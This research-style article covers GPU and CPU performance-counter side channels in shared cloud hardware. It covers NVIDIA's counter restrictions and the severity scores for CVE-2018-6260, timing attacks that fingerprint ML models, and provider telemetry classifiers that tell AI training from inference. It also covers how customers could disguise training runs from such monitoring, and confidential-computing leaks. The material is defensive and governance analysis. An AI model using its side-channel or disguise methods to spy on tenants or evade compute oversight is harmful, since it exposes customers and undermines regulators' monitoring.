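Connecting GPUs through switches should remove much of the leak, because each link between a GPU and a switch carries only that GPU's traffic. If an observer has a whole GPU, the total counters on its links should count only the observer's own data. Some connections are still shared. Larger A100 systems, for example, join two groups of eight GPUs with links between their switches, and several GPUs can use each link.

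NVIDIA also sells systems that connect 72 GPUs across a rack, and these need stronger separation if several customers share the rack. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, an operator can divide the rack into partitions and give each link to a single customer. The switches enforce the division, so a customer can't undo it from inside a virtual machine.

Operators have to set up these partitions themselves, because all 72 GPUs start out in one. Changing the partitions interrupts running work, and NVIDIA advises that the separation provided by job-scheduling software is often enough. A provider that rents a whole rack to one customer has no reason to divide it, but if several customers share a rack, the default would leave them all in the same partition.

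Nobody seems to have published a test of whether counters leak across NVSwitch partitions. On Google's V100 machines, the counters leaked even though the virtual machines couldn't exchange data. Giving each customer exclusive links is a stronger measure because it removes the shared component. Encrypting the data on a link wouldn't hide the amount of data sent.

NVIDIA's response to *PAGE404* is the closest thing to a public reply to these findings. The company's statement that untrusted customers don't share NVLink is consistent with its advice on partitions, but the two virtual machines on Google's cloud had GPUs joined by NVLink. The researchers presumably rented both machines, so their test doesn't show how often Google placed unrelated customers on machines linked this way.

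NVIDIA also called the leakage coarse, but even a coarse signal can reveal private details. On the much newer GH200, *PAGE404* estimated how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. It put the observer and the victim in separate containers because NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines, which gives each customer their own driver, doesn't support the GH200's type of processor. The result therefore shows that newer hardware can still leak between customers, but doesn't establish that it leaks between virtual machines.

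## Why do production systems usually block the counters?

Production systems usually block the counters because counts from shared hardware can reveal one user's work to another. NVIDIA began restricting its GPU counters in 2019, after researchers showed that they leak information, and hypervisors normally hide CPU counters from virtual machines. Operators also have practical reasons to block them, such as the small number of physical counters. But the restrictions have large gaps, and an attacker who shares a GPU with a victim can often identify the victim's model using only a clock.

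### How NVIDIA responded to the 2018 research

Naghibijouybari and colleagues told NVIDIA about their GPU attacks before publishing them in October 2018. In a notice dated November 9, NVIDIA (2018) promised a driver update and rated the problem's severity as low (2.2 out of 10). The problem is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, as CVE-2018-6260. According to that entry, the counters may give access to "application data processed on the GPU", but only to an attacker who already has access to the machine.

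The update arrived in February 2019. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2019) lists version 419.17 for Windows and 418.43 for Linux on consumer GPUs, along with updates for data-centre GPUs and for the software that divides a GPU among virtual machines. Installing the update gave little protection unless administrators also restricted access to the counters themselves. According to NVIDIA's release notes, quoted in the forum thread *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*, developers need the counters for NVIDIA's own tuning tools, which is presumably why the update left them open.

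The current rule is stricter. According to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, the help page for the error that blocked users see, installing a recent driver can itself disable access for regular users, who then need administrator rights or an administrator's permission.

Starting with the R610 series of drivers, an administrator can give that permission to individual users or groups, for either their own work on the GPU or the whole device. The narrower option should keep users from reading totals that include everyone's traffic, but it may not stop the 2018 attack, in which the spy program read only its own counts.

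Administrators can't limit a permission to one GPU, so it applies to every GPU the user can already use. The older all-or-nothing switch still works for now, and if an administrator has used it to open the counters to everybody, the finer permissions have no effect.

### Why the two severity scores differ

The US National Vulnerability Database gave the same flaw a score of 5.5, or medium, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018). Both scores use version 3 of CVSS, a standard formula for rating security flaws, but they are based on different judgements.

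| What CVSS considers | NVIDIA | US database |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker has to be | On the machine | On the machine |
| Account the attacker needs | Ordinary user | Ordinary user |
| Difficulty of the attack | High | Low |
| Whether somebody else has to do something first | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Score | 2.2 | 5.5 |

The formula adds a score for how easy the attack is to a score for how much harm it does, then rounds up. NVIDIA's judgements give 0.8 for ease and 1.4 for harm, and the database's give 1.8 and 3.6. About two-thirds of the gap between the totals therefore comes from the disagreement over how much confidential information an attacker can get.

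On that point, NVIDIA's rating seems to fit the evidence better. CVSS reserves a high rating for attacks that expose all of a program's data, or a part as sensitive as an administrator's password. Experiments with GPU counters have revealed which model or website someone was using and roughly how large a network's layers were, but not a model's weights or the text of a prompt.

NVIDIA's judgement that someone else must act before the attack can work is less convincing. An AI service runs all day anyway, so the attacker doesn't depend on a victim doing something like opening a file. Changing that rating alone would raise NVIDIA's score only from 2.2 to 2.5.

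Neither score measures the risk to a particular service. NVIDIA describes its score as an average across many kinds of installation. A desktop computer with one user rarely has anybody to spy on, but a company that runs a secret model on a GPU shared with strangers could lose something valuable even from a leak that CVSS rates as low. The seven other flaws in the 2019 bulletin scored between 6.5 and 8.8, mostly because they could let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges.

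### How Linux and hypervisors restrict CPU counters

According to the Linux kernel documentation, a permission level controls ordinary users' access to CPU counters. At −1, the most open level, they can monitor almost anything. At 0 they can still take system-wide counts, such as the traffic through the memory controller. At 1 they can monitor only individual processes, and at 2 only while those processes are running their own code rather than the kernel's.

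Linux's *perf_event_paranoid* setting defaults to 2, according to Sysctl Explorer's reference page. Linux Audit notes that systems based on Debian, a popular version of Linux, may offer stricter levels. The default blocks the totals for shared hardware but still lets a program count its own cache misses, which a neighbour's activity can increase. This is more permissive than NVIDIA, which blocks ordinary users from its GPU counters altogether.

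Linux's developers restricted access partly because the software that reads the counters can also capture the contents of processor registers and data from a program's memory. The kernel documentation describes these as the information most likely to be sensitive.

A virtual machine has an additional barrier, because its operating system can read only the counters that the hypervisor provides. Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, gives virtual machines no access by default, although an administrator can grant it. Red Hat's *Virtual Performance Monitoring Unit (vPMU)*, which covers an older version of its virtualisation software, also describes the feature as off by default.

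Even when an administrator turns the counters on, the virtual machine doesn't get direct access to the hardware. Broadcom's *Using Virtual CPU Performance Monitoring Counters* explains that VMware's hypervisor handles each request and stops a virtual machine's counts whenever that machine isn't running. The counts therefore leave out events that occur while a neighbour is using the same core. They can still include extra cache misses caused by a neighbour on another core.

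### What cloud customers can read

Cloud providers have gradually opened CPU counters to customers, starting with those who don't share hardware. Gregg (2017), in *The PMCs of EC2*, announced that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had made the counters available on dedicated hosts, physical servers that a single customer rents.

AWS now offers some counters on smaller machines too. *Debugging performance* explains that customers generally get all the standard CPU events if they rent a virtual machine large enough to fill a whole processor. Smaller sizes get a reduced set in most newer product families and none in some older ones. On bare-metal machines, which run without the provider's hypervisor, customers can read all the hardware's counters, including those for the whole system's memory bandwidth.

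Google Cloud turns the counters off by default, but customers using certain machine types can enable them at one of three levels. According to Google Cloud's *PMU overview*, the lowest level covers basic events such as completed instructions and clock cycles. The middle level adds other events inside each core, including those in its second-level cache, and the highest adds events outside the core, such as those in the third-level cache.

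Google Cloud offers the highest level of counter access only on C4 machines with 144 or 288 virtual processors and a few sizes of M4, a series with very large memory, according to its *Enable the PMU in Compute Engine instances*. A4X, a series with NVIDIA GPUs for AI work, supports only the two lower levels. Customers on Google's C3 bare-metal machines get full access without enabling anything, according to Intel.

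*Profiling on HB Series with AMD uProf* (Salas, 2023) lists four groups of Microsoft Azure virtual machines with counters, all for high-performance computing.

Arellano explains in *Get The Most Out of Your Intel Cloud Infrastructure* that counts for hardware shared by several cores could leak information about a virtual machine's neighbours, so providers either withhold them or release a few after checking them carefully. That fits the policies of AWS and Google, which generally offer the most detailed counts to customers who have a whole processor to themselves.

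Arellano found that events outside a Google customer's chosen level seem to return zero instead of an error message, so an inexperienced customer could mistake a blocked counter for an idle component.

### Reasons besides security

Physical counters are scarce. A server processor can count many kinds of events but typically only four to eight at a time, as Briongos, Malagón and colleagues (2017) explain in *CacheShield*. The host may need some of these counters itself. On VMware, a virtual machine usually can't use a counter that the server's firmware or the hypervisor is already using, according to Broadcom.

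Counters also make it harder to move a running virtual machine, which providers do to balance load or repair a server. Different processors count different events, so a program that is reading a counter when the machine moves may get meaningless numbers. Microsoft advises against moving virtual machines with active counters between servers with different Intel hardware. VMware checks that both processors offer the same events before it allows a move. It also doesn't let a virtual machine use counters together with the feature that makes different generations of processors look alike.

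Profiling can slow programs down and produce a lot of data. Salas advises Azure customers to profile only a few of a program's parallel processes, or to keep the measurement short. AWS warns that one detailed mode on its own processors can produce many gigabytes. This is a weaker reason for a provider to block the counters, because these problems mostly affect the customer who chose to profile.

On a machine with many users, the operating system can limit the resources that profiling uses without blocking the counters. Linux caps the memory that an ordinary user's profiling sessions can take. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, a user on an eight-core machine gets about 4 MB, and the first session can use all of it, leaving none for the next.

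### The case for leaving the counters open

Briongos and colleagues argued that cloud customers should have access to counters to detect attacks. An attacker who spies through a shared cache increases the victim's cache misses. Software inside the victim's virtual machine can detect the increase and respond, for example by triggering a move to another server.

Researchers built a monitor that watches only the program that needs protection and requires nothing from the provider except access to the counters. It quickly detected the attacks they tried, with few false alarms, including Flush+Flush, which was designed to evade such monitoring. Watching only that program also takes far less work than watching every program on a server. An earlier system, CloudRadar, needed three processor cores just for detection.

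Briongos and colleagues also answered two objections. They said a provider could deal with the problem of migration by moving virtual machines only within groups of identical servers. They responded to the fear that attackers would misuse the counters by saying that the hypervisor shows each virtual machine only its own counts, and that attackers can already detect cache misses by measuring time.

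Separate counts don't fully isolate customers, because one customer's activity can still change another's counts. Their own monitor relies on this effect to detect an attacker from a victim's cache misses, and an attacker could use it to learn about a victim from the attacker's own cache misses.

The argument about substitutes is stronger, but it doesn't always hold. In Zhang and colleagues' NVLink experiments, timing could replace the counters on two GPUs, but only partly on eight and not at all between virtual machines on Google's cloud.

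It is also unclear how well the defence would work for an AI service. Briongos and colleagues tested it on encryption software, which does small, regular tasks. Hadad and Guri found that a single request to an AI model can cause billions of cache misses. An attacker's extra misses could easily go unnoticed among so many.

Customers also lose a useful tool when providers block the counters. Arellano reports that Netflix moved one of its services to AWS machines with three times as many virtual processors, but the service handled only 25% more requests. Counter readings showed that the processors kept interfering with one another's cached data. After fixing this, Netflix handled 3.5 times as many requests on the same machines. These machines were among the few sizes in their product family that offered counters, so engineers using a smaller size could not have diagnosed the problem this way.

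Providers have since offered counters on more virtual machines, which brings them closer to the position of Briongos and colleagues. But CacheShield looks for attacks on the last-level cache, and Google offers events from that cache only on its largest machines.

### Where the counters are still open

The counters are usually blocked for ordinary users who share one operating system and for customers with small virtual machines, but not for people who administer their own machines.

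| Who wants to read the counters | What they can normally read |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user of a shared Linux server with current default settings | CPU counts for their own programs, but no GPU counters |
| Customer with a small virtual machine | No CPU counters, or a reduced set |
| Customer with a whole GPU in a virtual machine | GPU counters, after opening them as administrator |
| Customer with a bare-metal server | Nearly everything, including total memory traffic |
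| Developer on their own workstation | Everything |

An administrator can easily open the GPU counters to every user. NVIDIA publishes a short script that does this on Linux, and on Windows the setting is in a menu. Development machines often need open counters, which pose little risk if the machine has only one user. But a company that later uses such a machine, or a copy of its configuration, to serve customers could accidentally leave the counters open.

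The restriction can also fail for technical reasons. NVIDIA warns that the control panel in Windows driver 425.25 may ignore the setting on its Tesla data-centre GPUs.

Customers who rent only a container have less control than those who rent a virtual machine. They can read GPU counters only if the operator allows access to them on the host or starts the container with special permission. An operator that keeps the defaults therefore blocks the counters for all its container customers.

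Shared research clusters are probably the most important exception. Researchers need to profile their programs but rarely have administrator rights, and several of them may use one GPU. Before the R610 drivers, an administrator who wanted to let one researcher profile generally had to open the counters to everybody or give that person a broader privilege. The newer permissions for single users and groups should help, but only on clusters that have the new drivers and no longer use the old switch. It is unknown how many clusters leave their counters open.

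### Leakage without counters

Blocking the counters helps most where isolation has already removed contention between programs. When two programs share a whole GPU, an attacker can use a clock instead of the counters for many purposes.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated this in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* on GPUs that several programs took turns using. Their spy program times a very small task. If the GPU switches to the victim before the task finishes, the measured time grows by the length of the victim's turn. The lengths of the victim's turns depend on its kernels, so a series of these lengths can serve as a fingerprint.

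The test targeted 20 image classifiers while they were being trained. The attack identified the right one with an average F1 score of 94.4%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. It worked almost equally well with two different sets of training images, so the traces evidently depended mainly on the model. The attack's classifier chose from a list of known models and would not have reconstructed an unknown one, although Kim and colleagues call this model recovery.

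Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. With a fixed number running in the background, the average F1 score was 85.9%. When the number varied a lot, the score fell as low as 50.2%. A busy shared GPU would probably be closer to the second case.

The researchers also identified which of 200 popular websites someone had opened in Chrome. Their classifier's first guess was right 92% of the time with ordinary time-slicing and 94% with MPS on. Naghibijouybari and colleagues had achieved 93% precision using counters on 200 websites. The measures and the GPUs differ, so the comparison is rough, but attackers seem to have lost little at this task when NVIDIA blocked the counters.

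Attackers may have lost more against unknown models. On a time-sliced GPU, Wei and colleagues had used counters to recover the sequence of a network's layers, a harder task than picking a model from a list. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same models and GPUs.

*TEXAS*, Motta's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano from the 2025–26 academic year, uses contention instead of performance counters. Two small spy programs run one after the other, and each measures how much the victim slows down a different part of the GPU. They need no special permission, because any program on the GPU can read the clock they use.

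Motta tested 30 models in five categories, including transformers, image generators and cryptocurrency mining, on three consumer GPUs. When trained on the same type of GPU, the classifier identified the category with an F1 score above 0.90 on all three. Scores for identifying the exact model ranged from 0.63 for models with similar structures to 0.96 for more distinctive ones. An attacker trying to tell apart two language models of similar design would probably score near the lower end of that range.

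## What can a cloud provider still learn from its own monitoring?

A provider's routine monitoring can reveal when a customer's AI service is busy, roughly how large its model is, and whether the customer is training a model or using one to answer requests. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using nine ordinary GPU readings taken once a second. Such infrequent readings can't show a model's layers, and a provider that rents out whole GPUs may not be able to read their counters at all.

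### Why blocking customers doesn't block the provider

The restrictions on counters apply to ordinary users and virtual machines but not to administrators, and the provider administers every machine whose operating system it runs.

Reading a customer's memory would often reveal much more than telemetry, but it would normally break the provider's own rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that providers don't access customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the machines running or comply with the law. Providers collect telemetry as a normal part of the business, so it could expose a customer even if nobody opens the customer's files.

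### What a provider can measure from outside

How much a provider can see depends mostly on whose operating system controls the GPU. DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring software, gets its readings through the GPU's driver. NVIDIA's *Data Center GPU Manager* (2018) describes it as an agent, a program that runs on each host system. On a container service, the provider manages that system and can run DCGM itself. When a customer rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU, the driver normally runs inside the virtual machine, so the provider needs the customer to run DCGM there.

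| What the customer rents | What the provider can measure alone | What needs software on the customer's side |
|---|---|---|
| Container | CPU and GPU counters, power, network traffic | Details of the application, such as tokens generated |
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Host CPU counters, power, network traffic, management-controller readings | GPU memory activity and the GPU's own counts of link traffic |
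| Bare-metal server | Power, network traffic, management-controller readings | CPU and GPU counters |

A management controller is a small computer on the server's main board. It reports temperatures, power draw and faults regardless of what the customer's operating system is doing.

An AI service does most of its work on the GPU, so the CPU's counts of instructions and cache misses reveal fairly little about the model. Traffic between the CPU and the GPU is more useful. Many server processors count the bytes that cross their PCIe connections, and the host can read these totals even if it can't read the GPU's own counters.

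The provider also runs the network and knows how much data enters and leaves each machine, and when, even if the data is encrypted.

### What DCGM records

Where a provider can run DCGM, it gets most of the traffic figures that an outside observer would want. NVIDIA lists these fields among others:

| Field | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Memory activity | Share of clock cycles in which data moves to or from the GPU's memory |
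| PCIe traffic | Bytes per second sent and received, including protocol headers |
| NVLink traffic | Bytes per second sent and received, without headers |
| Activity by number format | Share of cycles in which the units for 16-, 32- or 64-bit numbers are busy |

DCGM normally takes one reading a second. When it can't collect every metric at once, it alternates between groups of metrics and estimates the rest. In NVIDIA's example for its T4 GPU, however, memory, PCIe and NVLink traffic belong to separate groups that DCGM can collect at the same time, so someone tracking data movement wouldn't lose any readings to this alternation.

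The memory field is less informative than separate byte counts because it combines reads and writes. A provider can estimate the total volume by multiplying the reading by the GPU's peak bandwidth. On a B200, which can move 8 TB per second, a reading of 0.6 over one second means about 4.8 TB was moved. But the provider can't calculate the ratio of reads to writes, which helps identify layers and distinguish processing a prompt from generating an answer.

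### What one-second averages keep and lose

Loading a model creates a burst of traffic that reveals the model's approximate size, even in one-second averages. A co-tenant who arrives later misses this burst, but the provider's monitoring is usually running before the customer's software starts.

A cloud provider can repeatedly estimate a model's size during a long training run, because developers regularly save copies of the model in case a machine fails, and each copy creates a burst of traffic to storage. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, a copy is at least 140 GB, and often several times that because it also includes other data needed to resume training.

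A provider can also tell from one-second readings when a service is in use. Panigrahy and colleagues measured a rate of 15.5 tokens per second. At that rate, a provider could estimate the length of an answer to within about 16 tokens if requests don't overlap.

At one reading per second, a provider can't make out single layers or the repeating pattern of short training steps. A run that updates its weights every ten seconds produces a pattern that repeats every ten readings, but one that updates them five times a second looks steady.

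A provider could get separate figures for each kernel only by using a profiler, which would slow programs so much that customers would notice immediately. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, another 2026 project, which used 24 profiler counters to tell families of AI models apart with 87–93% accuracy. Programs took 13 to 54 times as long to run with the profiler on.

The provider has a big advantage in recognising a known model because it can run every public model on the same machines its customers rent. This avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with unfamiliar hardware, and the provider can make its recordings with no other programs disturbing them. Heim and colleagues cite work on telemetry from an MIT computing cluster in which classifiers were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads with ten different architectures. Coarse readings can therefore narrow down the architecture, at least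 when the candidates are known.

### What providers use the measurements for

Capacity planning is probably the most common reason to collect traffic counts. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a university that monitored memory, PCIe and NVLink traffic on its GPU cluster, using a system designed to run for several months on hundreds of GPUs. The standard utilisation figure wasn't good enough, because a job using only one of an A100's 108 compute units can still appear 100% busy. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) analysed DCGM counters from Perlmutter, an American supercomputer, to help its operators schedule jobs. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) used DCGM readings to predict how much power a job would draw while it was still running.

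Operators also need measurements to bill customers and find faults. DCGM can summarise a whole job for accounting. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, a program ran for 110 seconds, used about 15,800 joules and occupied at most 213 MB of GPU memory. DCGM can also warn operators about memory errors or overheating, and can automatically reset a faulty GPU.

A provider needs more detailed monitoring to predict how much the virtual machines on one server will slow each other down, so that it can move one of them in time. *CloudFormer* (Shahbazinia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict this without looking inside the virtual machines. It used 103 measurements per virtual machine, collected every second, including CPU use, completed instructions and cache misses, along with the averages of the same measurements for the machine's neighbours. Nearly all of these come from the host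 alone, although measuring unused memory usually requires a small driver inside the virtual machine.

CloudFormer uses these 206 figures to estimate how fast a program is running compared with its speed on an otherwise empty server. The researchers ran 11 applications on a test server, trained the system on seven and tested it on the other four, then repeated this with six different splits. Its estimates were off by an average of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for a random forest. If a program was running at 70% of full speed, a typical estimate would be about 62% or 78%.

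One half of CloudFormer tracks changes over time, while the other uses only each measurement's average over the run. The second half alone had an error of 8.65 points, so averaging over the whole run preserved most of the useful information. CloudFormer doesn't need to identify the application, but a provider that keeps 103 measurements per second for every virtual machine could probably also use them to train a classifier that identifies it.

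Abuse detection comes closer to identifying what customers run. *CloudShield* (He and Lee, 2021), an earlier system, reads 13 CPU counters for each processor core every 10 milliseconds. A neural network predicts the next set of readings from the previous ones. If the prediction errors differ from those of normal workloads, the system pauses the customer's main program and compares the remaining activity with recordings of known attacks and approved programs.

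The comparison is necessary because unusual activity is often harmless. When a compiler ran alongside AI training, the first step alone flagged 78% of the readings as abnormal. Across all the harmless programs He and Lee tested, the second step correctly recognised 99%. With both steps and five consecutive readings, the system raised false alarms in 0.34% of cases and missed 0.06% of attacks. These are good results for nine attacks and five main workloads on one server, but a public cloud runs far more kinds of program. To keep false alarms low there, the provider would need a large library of recordings, as it would for fingerprinting.

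### Can telemetry tell AI training from other work?

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use providers' measurements to help enforce rules on AI. They argued that a provider could distinguish large-scale training from inference and estimate how much computing a customer had used, without reading any code or data. Their main example was US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until the government rescinded it in January 2025.

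They assessed the signals that providers could use and how hard it would be for a customer to disguise each one.

| Signal | Can a provider collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware requested and hours used | Yes, already does for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power draw | Yes, and some already do | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between and within servers | Yes, and some already do | Yes, but possibly at a substantial cost |
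| Use of compute units and memory bandwidth | Yes, but difficult on bare-metal servers | Yes, but possibly at a substantial cost |
| Operations by number format | Yes, but unusually detailed for one customer | Yes, but possibly at a moderate cost |
| Changes to weights in memory | Not with current tools | Difficult |

The least detailed signals are the hardest to disguise. From billing records alone, a provider can make a useful estimate of how much computing a customer has used. For example, 10,000 GPUs with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days if they ran at 40% of that speed. With telemetry, the provider can measure this percentage instead of assuming it.

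Heim and colleagues suggested that providers identify the type of work by recording examples on each relevant kind of hardware, training a classifier, asking large customers what they are running and checking their answers against the readings. In interviews with six commercial providers, they learned that many already collected suitable data to optimise their services. But they warned that researchers had tested most published classifiers only on programs they ran themselves, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if mistakes led a provider to report innocent customers.

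Rahman and Tajdari have since tested the idea on much more varied hardware, recording 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200. They measured GPU use, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and PCIe traffic. Training is recognisable partly because updating a model takes about twice as much computation as running it forwards, so training on a token uses roughly three times as much energy as just processing it.

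When the researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was at least 99.4%. A classifier trained on only one consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, so a provider needs training data from a variety of GPUs. Disguised training workloads evaded early versions of the classifier. After retraining, it caught most disguises, but its accuracy on the hardest new ones was only 43–87%.

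The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training. Each time a provider checked 1,000 GPUs that were doing no training, it would get about 31 false alarms. It could reduce that number by checking only customers with enough hardware for a large training run, as Heim and colleagues recommended.

A customer who controls the operating system can falsify the readings that an agent inside it reports. Power measurements avoid this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU and recorded five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, when power draw briefly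 dips because memory bandwidth limits the GPU.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways to disguise training as inference, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. That supports Heim and colleagues' view that hiding a workload is expensive. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the methods, even when it had been given no examples of the method being tested. It missed more of the training hidden by the fourth method, which mixes small updates with a lot of ordinary inference, until they added a rule to look for the power dip.

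*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a system that needed no examples of training workloads. It learned what idle periods and inference look like, then flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of undeclared training and all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would give a provider with 10,000 GPUs more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

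These power experiments used a dedicated probe. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second. A far lower rate worked nearly as well, but even that was thousands of times faster than routine monitoring, so a provider would have to install extra equipment to repeat the experiments. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes using the timing and memory behaviour of computations on the GPU when an observer trusts neither the machine nor the vendor's counters.

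None of these classifiers recovers a model's design. But whether a workload is training or inference is commercially sensitive information, because it can reveal that a company that appears to resell someone else's model is developing its own.

### How the measurements could reach other people

The provider's own engineers are the people most likely to see a customer's telemetry, since they need it to find faults and plan capacity. Telemetry contains no prompts or weights, so a provider may guard it less closely than customer files. An engineer who knows which customer rents a group of GPUs could notice that the customer had started a large training run or lost half its users.

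An intruder who broke into the metrics store could get months of readings for many customers without renting a GPU beside any of them. If the readings carry workload labels, as they do on NVIDIA's Run:ai platform, the intruder wouldn't need to guess whose activity they show.

Some telemetry also goes to third parties. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, lists power draw, GPU memory use and total NVLink bandwidth among the metrics it handles, and it can also forward readings from NVIDIA's DCGM exporter. If an AI company installs such software in its own virtual machines, the monitoring vendor receives GPU readings that the cloud provider can't collect from outside those machines.

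Governments can demand records too. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of several large and small providers and reported that they share customer and usage records to comply with enforceable government requests. The location of the data centre doesn't necessarily prevent this. The US passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after struggling to obtain data that American providers stored abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese companies to assist with intelligence work when directed.

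A provider that competes with its customers has the strongest commercial reason to study their telemetry. Google rents out hardware and develops its own models, and Heim and colleagues note the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. Such a provider already knows from billing records how many GPUs a rival rents. Telemetry could also show how efficiently the rival uses them, how long its training runs last and how quickly demand grows after it releases a model. The rival can't easily detect this analysis, so it has to rely on the provider's contract and internal controls. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers state clearly in their terms of service how they collect, store and use detailed measurements.

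Finally, a provider might publish its measurements, for example to help customers choose a less busy server. If only two customers share a machine, either one can subtract their own traffic from the published total to get the other's. Averages over many machines hide individual customers much better. Google and Alibaba have published usage records from their clusters for research, but according to Shahbazinia and colleagues, such public datasets typically contain readings taken minutes or hours apart and hide most details of the workloads.

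## How can the exposure be reduced while counters stay useful?

Confidential computing currently gives an AI service the strongest protection against its cloud provider. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, it switches off the performance counters for everyone, although the host can still see how much encrypted data goes in and out. Researchers have designed counters that stay readable but hide fine details. These would protect an encryption key well but barely disguise a large model, because its memory traffic is far larger than the details they hide.

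### What NVIDIA's confidential modes switch off

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it on Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU keeps secret from the host. A firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading most of the GPU's memory, and data sent between the CPU and GPU is encrypted.

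Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) that an observer could use performance counters to infer what the GPU is doing. The full-protection mode therefore disables them, even for the customer, so a developer who wants to find out why a program is slow has to use a separate development mode, which keeps the encryption but enables the counters.

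Before loading a model onto a GPU, a customer can check the GPU's attestation report, a signed record of its firmware and security settings, to see whether the development mode is on. A change of mode takes effect only after the GPU resets and wipes its memory, so a provider can't restore access to the counters while a customer's model is running. A developer can tune a program on test data in the development mode, then switch to full protection before serving real customers.

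Full protection also limits what the provider can learn through the server's management controller. This controller can normally report a GPU's temperature, firmware details and performance counters. In confidential mode, the GPU limits these reports to what Nertney and Mandakolathur call an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". The provider can still find a failing card but loses readings it might have used to plan capacity.

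Hopper and Blackwell both assign whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, so no other customer's program runs on them. On Hopper, a customer can have one GPU or a complete server with eight GPUs and the four switches that join them. Data travels between those eight GPUs unencrypted, so someone who attaches a probe to the links could read it. Blackwell encrypts this traffic and lets one virtual machine use up to eight GPUs.

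### What the host can still see

In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues tested confidential mode on H100 GPUs, acting as a malicious host. They tried to read every field in the GPU's control registers, which took about 4.2 million reads. On an ordinary GPU, 7.94% of the fields returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code and 1,042 fields (0.02%) still returned a value.

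NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't rule out that one of the 1,042 reveals activity. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them. They identified one visible register, which NVIDIA has reused from the GPU's memory-access counters and which now changes whenever a program causes a memory fault. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because such faults are rare.

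The host can also watch the driver in the virtual machine exchange commands with a small processor that manages the GPU. These commands pass through memory that the host can read. NVIDIA encrypts their contents but leaves the headers readable, including a sequence number and the number of slots each command takes up. If a command needs more than one slot, the number of slots is enough to identify its type with high accuracy.

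The time a transfer takes can also roughly reveal its size. Gu and colleagues measured 4,394 transfers between the driver and the management processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. They recommended encrypting the headers and either making every transfer take equally long or adding random delays.

These commands manage the GPU and don't carry the model's main data, and Gu and colleagues didn't try to identify a model from them. But a host can probably estimate a model's size more simply, by measuring the amount of encrypted traffic, because encryption doesn't shrink data and the weights have to pass through buffers that the host can see. Loading 70 billion 8-bit weights would produce about 70 GB of encrypted traffic.

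After that, very little data needs to cross. A 4,000-token prompt is about 16 KB of text, and the provider can already see its approximate length and arrival time on the network. The provider can no longer see the GPU's memory traffic, which could have revealed the model's width and depth or the growth of its key-value cache. It can still measure the GPU's power draw at the cable, which was enough for Gargiulo and Kulp to distinguish training from inference.

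The slowdown depends mostly on how much data moves between CPU and GPU. The GPU computes and accesses its own memory at normal speed, because NVIDIA doesn't encrypt data inside the GPU package. It considers an attack that opens the package too impractical to defend against. When NVIDIA launched the feature in 2023, the CPU's encryption speed limited transfers between CPU and GPU to about 4 GB per second. At that rate, 70 GB of weights takes over 17 seconds to load, but a text service that then exchanges a few kilobytes per request should hardly slow down.

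A service that keeps part of its model in main memory would slow down much more. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, one such model fetched about 58 GB of weights per second. At 4 GB per second, the same transfers would take more than 14 times as long. Blackwell GPUs can avoid this bottleneck by encrypting data directly on the PCIe link, if the CPU, firmware and driver support it.

### Intel's and AMD's policies for protected machines

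Intel and AMD made opposite choices about CPU counters. Intel's older system, SGX, protects part of a program, called an enclave, and the processor stops most of a core's counters while an enclave runs. Its newer system, TDX, protects whole virtual machines. The processor swaps the counters' contents whenever it enters or leaves a protected machine, so the host's counts exclude that machine's activity.

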